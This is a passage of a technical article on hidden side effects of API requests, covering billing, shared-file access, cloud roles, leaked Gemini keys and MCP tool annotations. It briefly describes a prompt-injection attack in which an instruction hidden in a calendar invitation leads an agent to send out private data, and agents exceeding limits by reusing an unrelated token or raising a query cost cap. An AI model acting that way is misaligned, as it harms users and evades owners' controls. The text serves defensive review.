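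Whatever the setting, the customer is charged immediately when a subscription goes from monthly to yearly billing, from free to paid, or into or out of a trial. With `none`, a customer who switches to a yearly plan also gets no credit for the unused part of the month. The reviewer sees only `price_5e6f`, which doesn't show whether the new plan is monthly or yearly.

A setting stored with the subscription determines whether Stripe charges the customer's saved payment method or emails an invoice for the customer to pay. The same update can therefore take money from one customer's card and send another customer an invoice.

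Leaving out an argument can also make the charge much too small. If a request changes the price without giving a quantity, Stripe sets the quantity to 1. Suppose Ana's firm has 40 seats at $20 each, and a program moves it to a $30 plan with the request above. The firm should pay $1,200 a month, but Stripe would bill it for one seat at $30. If the change happened halfway through the month, Stripe would also credit the firm $385 for the seats it seemed to have given up.

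### Who pays

The request usually doesn't name the payer. Depending on the service, it could be the sender, the owner of the data or a third person:

| Request | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Query a table that another company shares in BigQuery | The project that runs the query |
| Read a file in Amazon S3 | Normally the owner of the bucket |
| Add a team to Copilot | The enterprise |
| Move a Stripe subscription to a higher price | The customer who subscribes |

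The path of a BigQuery request names a project, and Google Cloud bills the account that an administrator has linked to that project. Two projects with similar names may be billed to different departments. The owner of a shared table pays nothing when other people query it, so a stranger who queries a published 40 TiB table can spend $250 by accident.

In S3, AWS's file storage service, bucket owners pay when other people use their buckets, unless they turn on Requester Pays, a setting that moves the charges to whoever sends the request. Until 2024, owners also paid for other people's requests that AWS refused.

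### The bucket that strangers wrote to

In 2024 a software engineer, Maciej Pocwierz, created an S3 bucket for a client project and uploaded a few test files. He later checked his billing page to confirm he was still within AWS's free allowance. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) reports that he found a $1,300 bill, after nearly 100 million PUT requests in a single day.

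None of these requests came from him. A widely used open-source tool had a placeholder bucket name in its default settings, and he happened to choose the same name. Every copy of the tool that still had those settings was trying to save its backups in his bucket. AWS rejected the requests because the senders had no permission, but still charged him for them.

Willison (2024), in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, gives AWS's price as $5 per million PUT requests. At that price, 100 million requests cost $500, well short of the $1,300 bill. InfoQ mentions an extra charge, applied to about half of the requests, for redirecting those that arrived in the wrong region. Neither account breaks down the rest of the bill.

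Requester Pays would not have helped, because AWS charged the bucket's owner for rejected requests even with that setting on. Anyone who knew a bucket's name could therefore run up its owner's bill on purpose, without a password or access to the files.

AWS refunded Pocwierz as an exception and then changed the rule. On 13 May 2024, it announced that bucket owners would no longer pay for "access denied" responses to requests from outside their own account or organization (AWS, *Amazon S3 will no longer charge for several HTTP error codes*, 2024). AWS (2024) acknowledged that a customer's report had led to the change. By 19 August, the new rule applied to every S3 operation in all regions (AWS, *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes*, 2024).

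The new rule fixes Pocwierz's problem, but it doesn't make all failed requests free. AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses* says that owners still generally pay for errors caused by the caller, apart from a list of exceptions. Owners still pay when AWS denies a request from a program in their own account, so an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden upload adds to its company's bill. Google Cloud generally doesn't charge for failed requests to its storage service.

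A reviewer could not have prevented the original bill by reading the request to create the bucket, because the request showed the bucket's name but not that other people's software was set to use the same name. InfoQ reports Pocwierz's advice to add random characters to bucket names, which makes such a collision very unlikely.

### Functions that trigger themselves

Cloud companies let developers upload a small program, called a function, that runs whenever a certain event happens. The developer pays for each run. Suppose the rooms company has a function that makes a smaller copy of every photo in a bucket:

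1. Someone uploads a photo of room 204.
2. The new file triggers the function.
3. The function saves a smaller copy in the same bucket.
4. The copy is also a new file, so it triggers the function again.

This is the same kind of loop as the two calendar rules described earlier, but here each turn costs money. With one copy per run, the number of runs grows steadily. If the function saves two copies, a small one and a medium one, each run triggers two more. After *n* rounds it has written this many files:

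*2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2*

After 20 rounds there would be about 2.1 million files, costing roughly $10 in write requests at the S3 price Willison quotes. After 30 rounds there would be 2.1 billion files, costing more than $10,700.

A limit on how many copies of a function can run at once would slow this down in practice. If 1,000 copies run at a time, and each takes a second and writes two files, they write 172.8 million files a day. Those writes still cost $864 a day, not counting any charges for running the function or storing the files.

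The upload that starts the loop looks ordinary, and so would a request to install the function. To spot the loop, a reviewer would have to compare the bucket that triggers the function with the bucket it writes to. Saving the copies in a different bucket breaks the loop. AWS can also detect some of these loops and stop them after about 16 runs, but it can't detect a loop that passes through a service it doesn't track.

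### What an agent or a stolen key can spend

An AI agent can produce a similar bill without any loop in the company's settings. Suppose the agent from the BigQuery example rejects its first result and tries four more versions of the query, each requesting only ten rows. Because the versions differ, BigQuery can't reuse an earlier answer, so all five queries read the whole table, for a total of 200 TiB and $1,250.

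200 TiB is also the default daily limit for a project, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits*. Individual users have no default limit, so one agent can use the project's whole allowance. If it did this every day for 30 days, the company would owe about $37,500.

The same calculation applies to a thief who has copied a credential. The server charges the credential's account, and a thief's request can be identical to the owner's. If the credential works in 20 projects, the default limits allow up to $25,000 a day in queries alone. The agent in the PocketOS case found a token that its owner had created for another purpose, so a company can't assume that an agent will use only the credential it was given.

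These are upper limits for one service, and most agents and thieves will spend less. But they show a reviewer how much a credential could cost if nobody looked at the individual requests.

### Alerts and limits

Companies can control spending in several ways, and some of the controls stop much less than their names suggest. BigQuery offers examples of most kinds:

| Control | What it stops | What it can break |
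|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | Nothing, because it only sends an email | Nothing |
| Maximum bytes for one query | A query whose estimate is over the limit | Some queries that would have cost less than the estimate |
| Daily quota for one user | That user's queries once they reach the quota | The user's other work that day |
| Daily quota for a project | Everyone's queries once the project reaches the quota | Reports and dashboards that share the project |
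| Maximum computing capacity | Spending above a fixed hourly rate | Speed, because queries share the capacity |

A budget alert depends on billing data, which arrives late. If AWS updates its figures three times a day at even intervals, a customer may wait up to eight hours for the next update. Pocwierz's bill grew by about $54 an hour, so it could have risen by more than $430 in that time. After the alert arrives, the customer still has to find the cause. S3 doesn't log requests by default, so Pocwierz had to turn on logging before he could see where they were coming from.

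A hard cap works faster but can turn an expensive mistake into an outage. If the agent uses all 200 TiB by nine in the morning, Google Cloud refuses everyone else's queries in that project for the rest of the day. A finance team that needs a report that afternoon might prefer to pay the extra $1,250. Giving the agent its own quota, for example 2 TiB a day, limits its spending to $12.50 a day and leaves the rest of the project's quota for other people.

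Capacity pricing avoids this sudden stop. The company sets a maximum number of "slots" (units of computing power), and BigQuery never uses more. At the June 2026 price of $0.04 per slot per hour, 100 slots cost at most $4 an hour, or $96 a day. A careless query then slows other queries instead of increasing the bill.

None of these controls caps the cost of storage. A service can refuse the next query, but it can stop charging for a stored table only by deleting the table or storing it for free. Few companies would want a spending limit that deletes their data.

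The maximum for a single query is especially useful to a reviewer because it is part of the request:

```
{"query": "SELECT * FROM web.clicks LIMIT 10",
 "useLegacySql": false,
 "maximumBytesBilled": "1099511627776"}
```

The long number is one TiB, so the reviewer can tell, without knowing the table's size, that this query can't cost more than $6.25 under the default pricing. BigQuery estimates that the query would read 40 TiB, so it rejects the query without charging for it.

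This limit applies to each query separately, so an agent could still send 200 queries of 1 TiB each. An agent can also raise the limit. Google Cloud's example error message includes the number of bytes the query needs, and an agent could copy that number into its next attempt. The company can prevent this by setting the limit in the program that sends the agent's requests, where the agent can't change it.

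## Requests that change who has access

A request that costs nothing and deletes nothing can still let hundreds more people read a file. Reviewers will probably look closely at a request that names a person and a role, such as "make Dan an editor". Moving a file or switching on a service can also change who has access, and those requests may not name anyone.

In a typical document service, a person may be able to open a file for several reasons:

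- **Direct grant:** someone shared the file with them by name.
- **Group:** someone shared it with a group they belong to.
- **Inheritance:** they can open the folder that contains it.
- **Link:** the file is open to anyone who has its address.
- **Role:** they are, for example, an administrator of the whole account.

A person's effective access is what they can do once the server has combined all of these and applied any restrictions:

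*effective access = (direct ∪ group ∪ inherited ∪ link ∪ role) − restrictions*

Some access restrictions don't override grants. In Google Drive, a folder can have an "Access removed" list, but Google warns that people on it can still get in through a group that has access. Other restrictions override grants without deleting them. If the manager of a shared drive bans sharing outside the organization, outsiders lose access, but their permissions stay on the files, so they regain access when the manager lifts the ban. The request to lift it only needs to set `domainUsersOnly` to false, so a reviewer wouldn't see who will regain access.

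### One file and 198 new readers

Suppose Ana keeps a salary spreadsheet in Google Drive. She owns it and has shared it directly with two people, her colleague Ben and an outside accountant, Dan. An AI agent that is tidying her files proposes this:

```
PATCH /drive/v3/files/1kQ8?addParents=0Bx7&removeParents=0Bp2
```

The request moves file `1kQ8` from another folder into Planning. The owner of Planning has shared that folder with a group of all 200 people at the firm, including Ana and Ben.

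According to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything inside it. If *D*(*x*) is the set of people who have access to *x* directly or through a group, and *R*(*x*) is everyone who can read it, then:

*R(x) = D(x) ∪ R(the folder that contains x)*

After the move, the number of readers is:

*|{Ana, Ben, Dan} ∪ {200 staff}| = 3 + 200 − 2 = 201*

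The spreadsheet had three readers and now has 201, so 198 people have gained access. Moving a file doesn't normally send them an invitation, so they may not notice it, but they can find it by searching.

The same rule applies at every level of a folder tree. An equally short request to move a folder of 500 such spreadsheets would have created 500 × 198 = 99,000 new combinations of reader and file. The exception is a folder with "limited access", which only its owner and people added to it directly can open.

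Microsoft's services follow different rules. Here is the result of moving the same spreadsheet, assuming that the same 200 people can read the destination:

| Move | What happens to the sharing | Readers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | The service keeps the file's own sharing and adds the folder's | 201 |
| OneDrive, between shared folders | The service replaces it with the folder's | 200 (Dan loses access) |
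| SharePoint, within one site | The service keeps the file's own sharing | 3 |
| SharePoint, one file to another site, with the option to keep sharing ticked | The service copies the file's own sharing | 3 |
| SharePoint, several files to another site | The service replaces it with the destination's | 200 (Dan loses access) |

The OneDrive row follows Microsoft's brief description, which doesn't discuss files that someone has shared individually. The SharePoint rows come from *Understanding SharePoint File Move Permissions Behavior*, a practitioner's write-up of experiments from October 2025. Those experiments used SharePoint's website, so a move through the API might behave differently. Even so, a reviewer who applies one service's rule to another could miscount the people with access by almost 200.

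Moving a file can also remove people's access to it. Google's *How file access works in shared drives* gives the example of a file in a sales team's shared drive, which is storage that belongs to a team instead of a person. Someone has also shared the file directly with five team members. If a manager moves the file out of the shared drive, those five keep their access and most of the team loses it.

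### When the rule itself changes

Google Drive users could once share a folder widely and remove individual people from one file inside it. Google (2025) announced that it would end this and that, from February 2026, the change would apply to every program using the API.

The change broke some scripts. In *Drive Inheritance*, an administrator describes a folder that all staff could open, containing files only certain staff could see. Their script used to remove everyone else from each file, but Drive began rejecting those requests and recommending limited access instead.

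This failure could expose data. Suppose a program creates a confidential file in a shared folder and then tries to remove most readers' access to it. Under the new rule, the first request succeeds and the second fails. If the program ignores the error, everyone with access to the folder can still open the file. A reviewer who approved both requests because the two had always worked together would have missed this exposure.

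Google said it would protect existing files by finding every item shared more narrowly than its folder and applying limited access to it. The announcement doesn't include the number of such items, which would help show how often people rely on a file being more private than its folder.

On individual files, this protection is also easy to lose. Google says that users who turn off the automatic limited access on a file can't turn it back on. For folders they can, but the name of the setting is confusing in a request:

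```
PATCH /drive/v3/files/0Cz4
{"inheritedPermissionsDisabled": false}
```

Setting "disabled: false" turns permission inheritance back on, so everyone who can open the parent folder can now open the subfolder too. A reviewer could easily misread the setting as leaving access unchanged.

### What a new member can read

A request that names a person may still not show how much that person will be able to read. This one gives a contractor, Eva, permission to read something:

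```
POST /drive/v3/files/0AHx/permissions?supportsAllDrives=true
{"type": "user", "role": "reader",
 "emailAddress": "eva@contractor.example"}
```

If `0AHx` is a file, Eva can read that file. If it is a shared drive, she becomes a member and can view everything in it except folders with limited access. The request path contains `files` in both cases.

Under Drive's old rule, a folder could contain files that some of the folder's readers couldn't see. If a manager moves such a folder into a shared drive, all the drive's members can see those files unless limited access protects them. Google allows only managers to move folders into shared drives because a move can change access broadly.

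It is hard to work out what someone gains access to by joining a group. Each file has a list of the people and groups that can open it, but a group usually has no list of the files its members can open. To find out what Eva would gain by joining a planning group, a reviewer would have to search every system where people might have shared something with that group. Adding her may also send an email or use up a paid seat, but those effects are easier to discover.

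Adding someone to a private channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, normally also lets them read the messages posted before they joined. The request contains the person's identifier and the channel's, but it doesn't show how much history the channel holds. That could be four years of messages, some of them perhaps about the person being added.

Microsoft Graph handles this better for group chats in Teams, Microsoft's equivalent. A request to add a member can include `visibleHistoryStartDateTime`, which sets how far back the person can read. If the caller omits it, the new member sees no earlier messages. A reviewer can therefore tell from the request whether Eva will get the history, but not what it contains.

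### Opening and closing a repository

On GitHub, a short request can make a private repository public:

```
PATCH /repos/anas-firm/booking-tools
{"private": false}
```

When a request makes a GitHub repository public, most reviewers will understand that everyone can read the code, but they are less likely to know the other consequences listed in GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*. The repository's Actions workflow history and logs also become public, and a log can reveal the name of another repository whose workflow this one uses. GitHub also disables all push rulesets, which restrict what people can upload, and permanently erases the repository's stars and list of watchers.

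To make this change on GitHub's website, a user has to type the repository's name and click a button whose label begins "I understand". The API request skips both steps, much as Railway's API used to skip the 48-hour delay that its dashboard applied to deletions.

Companies on GitHub's enterprise plan can also make a repository "internal". This gives every member of the enterprise read access, although the name sounds restrictive. If four people can read a private repository in an enterprise of 30,000, making it internal adds 29,996 readers.

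Sending `{"private": true}` doesn't fully reverse the first request. While the repository was public, anyone could have forked it, creating a separate copy that GitHub keeps connected to the original. GitHub's *Forks* explains that when a public repository becomes private, its public forks stay public in a network of their own. Anyone can still read a fork made during the hour the repository was public.

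### Why revocation doesn't recall copies

Revoking someone's access makes the server refuse their future requests. It has no effect on what they have already downloaded.

When an administrator removes a person from a private repository, GitHub deletes that person's private forks of it, although forks in other organizations can survive. The person keeps any copy they cloned to their own computer. GitHub makes the repository's owner responsible for ensuring that people who lose access delete confidential material, but the owner usually can't check whether they have.

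Suppose Ana notices the salary spreadsheet in the Planning folder after an hour and moves it back. In Google Drive, this limits access to three people again, because her direct grants to Ben and Dan are still on the file. But up to 198 other people may have a copy. If her company has a log showing that nine of them opened the file, she knows whom to ask, but she still can't tell whether any of them photographed the screen.

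Undoing the move can even remove access from people who should still have it. In OneDrive, moving a file from a shared folder to an unshared one makes it private, so Ana would have to share it with Ben and Dan again.

Granting access by mistake, even for a minute, may do harm that can't be undone, because anyone who copied data such as salary records still has it after the access is removed. Passwords and keys are an exception, because their owner can change them and make every copy useless. Removing access by mistake might delay a colleague's work for an afternoon. Reviewers should therefore be more cautious about requests that widen access than about those that narrow it, except where people urgently need the system.

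### Programs that act with a role

Programs need permissions too. In AWS, an administrator can create a role, which is a named set of permissions that a program can take on. A developer attaches a role when creating a cloud machine or a function. Shortened, the request for a function looks like this:

```
POST /2015-03-31/functions
{"FunctionName": "resize-photos",
 "Role": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/media-7"}
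```

The function can now do whatever `media-7` allows, and so can anyone who controls the function's code, even if their own account has far fewer permissions. In AWS's *Grant a user permissions to pass a role to an Amazon service*, a user called Alice has no S3 permissions, but if she can pass a role with S3 access to a service, that service can use S3 on her behalf.

AWS requires a user to have a permission called `iam:PassRole` before they can attach a role. It advises administrators to make sure the roles a user can pass don't grant more permissions than the user already has.

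A request that attaches the role `media-7` to a function doesn't show whether the role lets the function read one folder of photos or control the whole account. A reviewer needs to know what the role allows and who can change the function's code. Both can change later without another request to attach the role.

For most services, a user has to pass the role only once, during setup, and the program can keep using it after that. A later request to replace the function's code can therefore have serious effects without mentioning `media-7`.

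A role's name can also determine who can pass it. AWS's example policy lets a user pass any role whose name begins with `EC2-roles-for-XYZ-`. If an administrator creates a role with that prefix, the user can pass it immediately, although the request to create the role doesn't mention the user.

These grants are also easy to miss afterwards. `PassRole` is a permission, not an API call, so AWS's activity log has no entry for it. An investigator has to find the role in the log entry for creating or changing the function.

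### Enabling a service for old keys

In Google Cloud, a single request can turn on Google's Gemini AI models for a project:

```
POST /v1/projects/rooms-data/services/generativelanguage.googleapis.com:enable
{}
```

Until June 2026, this could also give strangers access to the project's data. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a report for the company Truffle Security, describes how this happened:

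1. A developer created an API key to show a Google map on a website and put it in the page's code, where any visitor could read it. Google's instructions said to do this, because the key mainly told Google which project to bill.
2. Perhaps years later, a colleague enabled Gemini in the same project for an experiment.
3. Unless someone had restricted the key to particular services, it now worked for Gemini too. A stranger who copied it could read files that the project had uploaded to Gemini, and the owner paid for the stranger's use of the models.

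Google didn't warn the developer. The person who enabled Gemini may not have known that the key existed, and the request doesn't mention it.

Truffle Security searched an archive of about 700 TiB of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included financial institutions and Google. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

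This is unusually direct evidence that enabling a service can widen access without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Leon doesn't say how many projects enabled Gemini without exposing a key. The archive also covers only part of the web. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another company, Quokka, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, but that count isn't limited to keys that worked for Gemini.

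The evidence of harm is weaker. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) repeats developers' accounts of surprise bills, including $82,000 in 48 hours and, in one case, $1 million. The accounts come from a forum, a chat group and an email, and they don't establish that each key was originally harmless.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behavior was intended. Google had some basis for this, since developers could always have restricted their keys. But new keys were unrestricted by default, and developers had little reason to restrict them because Google had told them the keys were not secret. On 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug.

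The Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, according to a notice from Google. Google also said it would reject all older "standard" keys from September 2026. The replacement keys work only for Gemini by default, and each acts under the identity of a particular service account, an account for programs.

The new rule should prevent a forgotten map key from giving access to Gemini. But it covers only Gemini, so an old unrestricted key presumably still gains access when someone enables another service that accepts such keys. Someone reviewing a request to enable a service would want to see the project's existing keys and their restrictions. They would also need to know which keys are public, and the company may have no record of that.

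### Tools that compute the change

For a file in Google Drive, a program can work out the effect of a move before sending the request:

1. List the permissions on the file.
2. List the permissions on the destination folder.
3. Replace each group with its members.
4. Apply the service's rule for moves and compare the readers before and after.

For Ana's spreadsheet, the result would be "198 people gain access, nobody loses it", which is much more useful to a reviewer than two folder identifiers. The third step may need administrator rights, because ordinary users can't always see who is in a group. After the move, the program can list the file's permissions again to check the result. Drive's `permissionDetails` field also shows which permissions the file inherited.

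Cloud companies offer ready-made tools for their own permission systems:

| Tool | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AWS policy simulator | Can this user or role carry out this action? | What the user can do through a service that has a stronger role |
| AWS IAM Access Analyzer, checking external access | Can anyone outside the account or organization reach this resource? | New access for people inside |
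| Google Cloud Policy Simulator | Which recent attempts to use a resource would have a different result under the new policy? | People who gain access but haven't tried to use it |

AWS's simulator is useful for checking a specific permission, such as whether Alice can read a certain bucket. It would correctly show that she can't read it herself, even if she could pass a suitable role to a service that can. If a policy allows access only from the office network, the person running the simulation also has to specify which network to assume.

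Access Analyzer starts from the resource instead of the user. It applies logical reasoning to the policy text to find outsiders who could gain access, so nobody has to guess which users to test. For some resource types, it can do this before anyone saves the new policy. A separate check compares a proposed policy with the current one and reports whether the new one allows any additional access. But that check uses only the two documents, so it wouldn't detect that a group named in both had grown from 20 members to 200.

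Google Cloud's simulator re-evaluates access attempts from the previous 90 days under the proposed policy. This works well for changes that remove access. If an administrator is about to cut off a program that reads a bucket every night, the simulator will list the program's past requests as newly refused.

The simulator works less well for grants. Suppose the administrator wants to open a bucket to 198 more people, none of whom has ever tried to read it. With no past attempts to replay, the simulator can report that nothing would change, even though all 198 could read the bucket a minute after the grant.

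A tool that only compares policies would probably have missed the Gemini problem. Enabling the service didn't require anyone to edit a user's or group's permissions, and Google says a standard key doesn't identify a caller. To detect the problem, a tool would have had to treat the key in the web page as a credential, though Google had told developers for years that it wasn't one.

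## What documentation and tool annotations tell a reviewer

Policy simulators exist only for a few large permission systems. For most other requests, a reviewer has to rely on what the service's developers wrote about the operation, which could be a web page, a machine-readable file, or a few labels attached to a tool.

### What a schema has room for

OpenAPI is a widely used format for describing an HTTP API in a file that programs can read. A shortened OpenAPI description of the rooms company's booking operation might look like this:

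```
paths:
  /v1/bookings:
    post:
      summary: Book a meeting room
      requestBody:
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              required: [room, day, hour]
              properties:
                room: {type: string}
                day: {type: string}
                hour: {type: integer, minimum: 8, maximum: 18}
                remind: {type: boolean, default: true}
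      responses:
        "201": {description: Booking created}
```

The file is useful to a reviewer because it lists the `remind` argument, which Ana's request leaves out, and shows that the argument defaults to true. It can also list the credentials the operation accepts and describe what the response will contain.

OpenAPI has no standard field for an operation's side effects, such as deleting dependent records, charging a card or giving someone access. The closest are `callbacks` and `webhooks`, which describe requests that the service sends to other programs. They give the format of those requests, but not which programs have subscribed or what those programs do in response. The `readOnly` field marks a piece of data that appears only in responses, such as a booking number. It doesn't mean that the operation only reads data.

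Developers can mention effects in the free-text description or add a custom field such as `x-sends-email`, but software that isn't written to read that field will ignore it.

An AI model normally gets a short description called a function schema, which contains the tool's name, a sentence or two about its purpose, and its arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification adds optional fields for a display title, icons, the output format, and "annotations", which describe the tool's behavior.

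If a tool's input schema includes `"additionalProperties": false`, a server that enforces it will reject any argument not defined in the schema. The tool would then reject a made-up `notifyUsers` switch instead of ignoring it and sending the emails anyway, but a reviewer still couldn't tell from the schema that the tool sends emails.

Developers are good at filling in the parts that MCP requires. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) checked the input schemas of 2,766 tools and found no serious errors, but more than half of the tools lacked the optional annotations.

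### Four hints and their defaults

MCP has had tool annotations since its March 2025 revision. Apart from a display title, there are four, and each is either true or false:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they be destructive, as opposed to only adding something? | true |
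| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | false |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool interact with an open world of outside entities? | true |

The second hint matters only if the tool isn't read-only. For the room booking, a developer might reasonably write:

```
{"name": "book_room",
 "annotations": {
   "readOnlyHint": false,
   "destructiveHint": false,
   "idempotentHint": false,
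   "openWorldHint": true}}
```

Two careful developers could set the last value differently for the same tool. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that "external" can mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own computer, depending on where the server runs.

The maintainers also describe how a client might use each hint. The client could skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn the user about a destructive one, or retry an idempotent one after a failure. It could also check an open-world tool's output for instructions planted by an attacker.

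At the time of that post, however, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest widely used feature was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on. A developer could therefore label every tool correctly without a human reviewer seeing the labels.

### The dispute over hints that nobody can check

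A developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Some MCP developers doubted that the hints would be useful if clients couldn't trust them. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, wrote during the original review that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but he wondered what a client could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

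The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The documentation for MCP's C# library, *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position because it warns clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

The defaults strengthen Spahr-Summers's objection. All four hints default to the worst case, so a developer who fills one in either repeats what a careful client already assumes or claims that the tool is safer, which isn't believable from an untrusted server. A warning could still help a client that ignores the defaults, and the maintainers say that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

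The hints are more useful when a company runs both the server and the client. Its security team can read the server's code, correct the labels, and then let the client approve read-only tools automatically. But most clients don't distinguish such a server from one downloaded from a stranger. According to the maintainers, these clients treat any installed server as trusted.

Even an honest developer may not know everything a tool does, because many MCP servers wrap a service that someone else runs. A developer who wrote a tool around Railway's `volumeDelete` call would probably have marked it as destructive, but might not have known that it also deleted the backups, since Railway's entry for the call didn't mention them.

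The maintainers accept most of this. They recommend sandboxes and network controls when a user needs a guarantee. They also distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which are enforced. Developers of autonomous agents often rely on sandboxes already and regard confirmation prompts as friction, while large companies want more annotations than MCP currently has.

### The July 2026 revision and the open proposals

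The July 2026 revision did not change the four hints. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists all changes since the previous November, and annotations aren't on the list. But some of the other changes affect how much the hints matter.

Under the new revision, a client can no longer reconnect and resume a response that broke off. The request is lost, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new number. This makes duplicate writes more likely, and `idempotentHint` is the only standard field that indicates whether repeating a request is safe.

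Calls over HTTP must now include the tool's name in a header, so a firewall can distinguish `search` from `delete_file` without reading the body. A server's developer can also have certain arguments copied into headers. In the specification's example, a tool called `execute_sql` runs database commands, and its `region` argument is copied into a header but its `query` is not. A firewall that reads only headers could therefore identify where the command was going but not whether it would delete anything.

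The revision also lets input schemas use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, the language they are written in. For example, a developer can now require a `reason` argument whenever `mode` is `delete`. This makes the rules for inputs more precise, but it doesn't add a way to describe effects.

In their March post, the maintainers counted five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features, including `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of the proposals, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps while using MCP in production.

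That proposal addresses a risk that comes from combining tools. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read text from strangers, and send messages out. An attacker can hide an instruction in a calendar invitation, and the agent may follow it and send the private data to the attacker. A tool that searches emails could provide one of these abilities, but no label on that tool alone can show whether the agent also has the others. Better labels on all the tools would let a client detect when a session has all three.

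A group with members from several AI and software companies is now reviewing the proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four drafts under discussion, including one for checks before a call. It also includes the question of whether annotations should be able to change between calls. The group can only make recommendations, and none of the drafts appears in the July list of changes.

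One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, questioned an early version of another proposal because he couldn't see what a client would do differently with the new labels. Whether clients would act differently is a fair test for any new field. A label such as "costs money" would pass only if clients displayed it or asked for confirmation.

### How many tools carry hints

Trofimov and Novikov took a census of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on 27 July 2026. They found 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 had an internet address. They requested a list of tools from each of those 9,234 servers without calling any tools. A little over half returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

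One publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Across all the tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. Without Pipeworx, those shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%.

Many of those hints may come from a template. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of tools from publishers other than Pipeworx, so about four in five Pipeworx tools had the same labels. The labels could all be correct if the tools only look things up, but the census data can't show whether they do, because the census recorded only what servers declare.

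Only 3.1% of the tools were explicitly marked as destructive, and removing Pipeworx barely changes that figure. It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 96.9% can't destroy anything. Another 26.0% had no hints at all, and under MCP's defaults a client should assume that each of those might be destructive. Adding the two groups gives:

*3.1% + 26.0% = 29.1%*

Without Pipeworx, the total is 50.4%. These figures are minimums, because some tools with only one or two hints are also treated as destructive by default. A client that follows the rules would therefore have to warn about at least half of the tools from other publishers, mostly because their developers left out the hints.

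### Why the samples disagree

Afsar's figures come from a different part of the same registry. He randomly sampled 400 servers that users install on their own computers through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript programs. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or giving it a password. The 195 that started offered the 2,766 tools mentioned above.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, looked at 100 server projects with many stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. Together with the smaller hand-picked sample that Afsar used for comparison, this gives five estimates:

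| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without Pipeworx | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Hand-picked local servers | about 200 | 41.5% |
| Random local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Pipeworx accounts for the entire gap between the first two rows. To learn what an agent will find on a typical server, a researcher should use the second row or count servers instead of tools.

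The 11.6-point gap between the second row and the random local servers could reflect a real difference between hosted services and small programs that people install, but chance could also explain much of it. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had annotations on all their tools, 122 had them on none, and the remaining one had no tools. The sample therefore contains 194 independent decisions, not one for each of its 2,766 tools. The largest server has 300 tools, or 11% of the total, so if its developer had decided differently, the figure would have moved by 11 points, which is almost the whole gap.

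Afsar argues that hand-picked samples make annotation look more common because they include many reference servers, which developers wrote as examples for others. Choosing well-known servers doesn't always have this effect, since the projects in the GitHub sample were popular and their tools had the fewest annotations of any sample. The hand-picked sample was also small, with only 16 servers that started.

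None of these samples measures how often people use each tool, so a well-labeled server that many people use counts the same as one that nobody uses. The census also leaves out all servers that run only on a user's computer, while Afsar leaves out servers that need a password or didn't start.

The all-or-nothing pattern suggests that developers who know about annotations usually add them everywhere, so a reminder in the software used to build servers might work well. In the census, 76.7% of annotating servers with several tools used more than one combination of hints, so most of those developers didn't just copy one set of labels.

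A tool without annotations may still have a good written description, but 65.2% of the 1,856 descriptions in the GitHub sample covered only the tool's basic function. Another 27.8% added some limits on its use, and only 7.0% included security restrictions or ways to prevent misuse.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Even a detailed description can be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what tools claim to do with what their code does. They define an inconsistent tool *T* like this:

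```
DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

Φ stands for the tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on its environment. The first part is true if the claimed functions differ from the actual ones, and the second if the tool has any effect that its description doesn't disclose.

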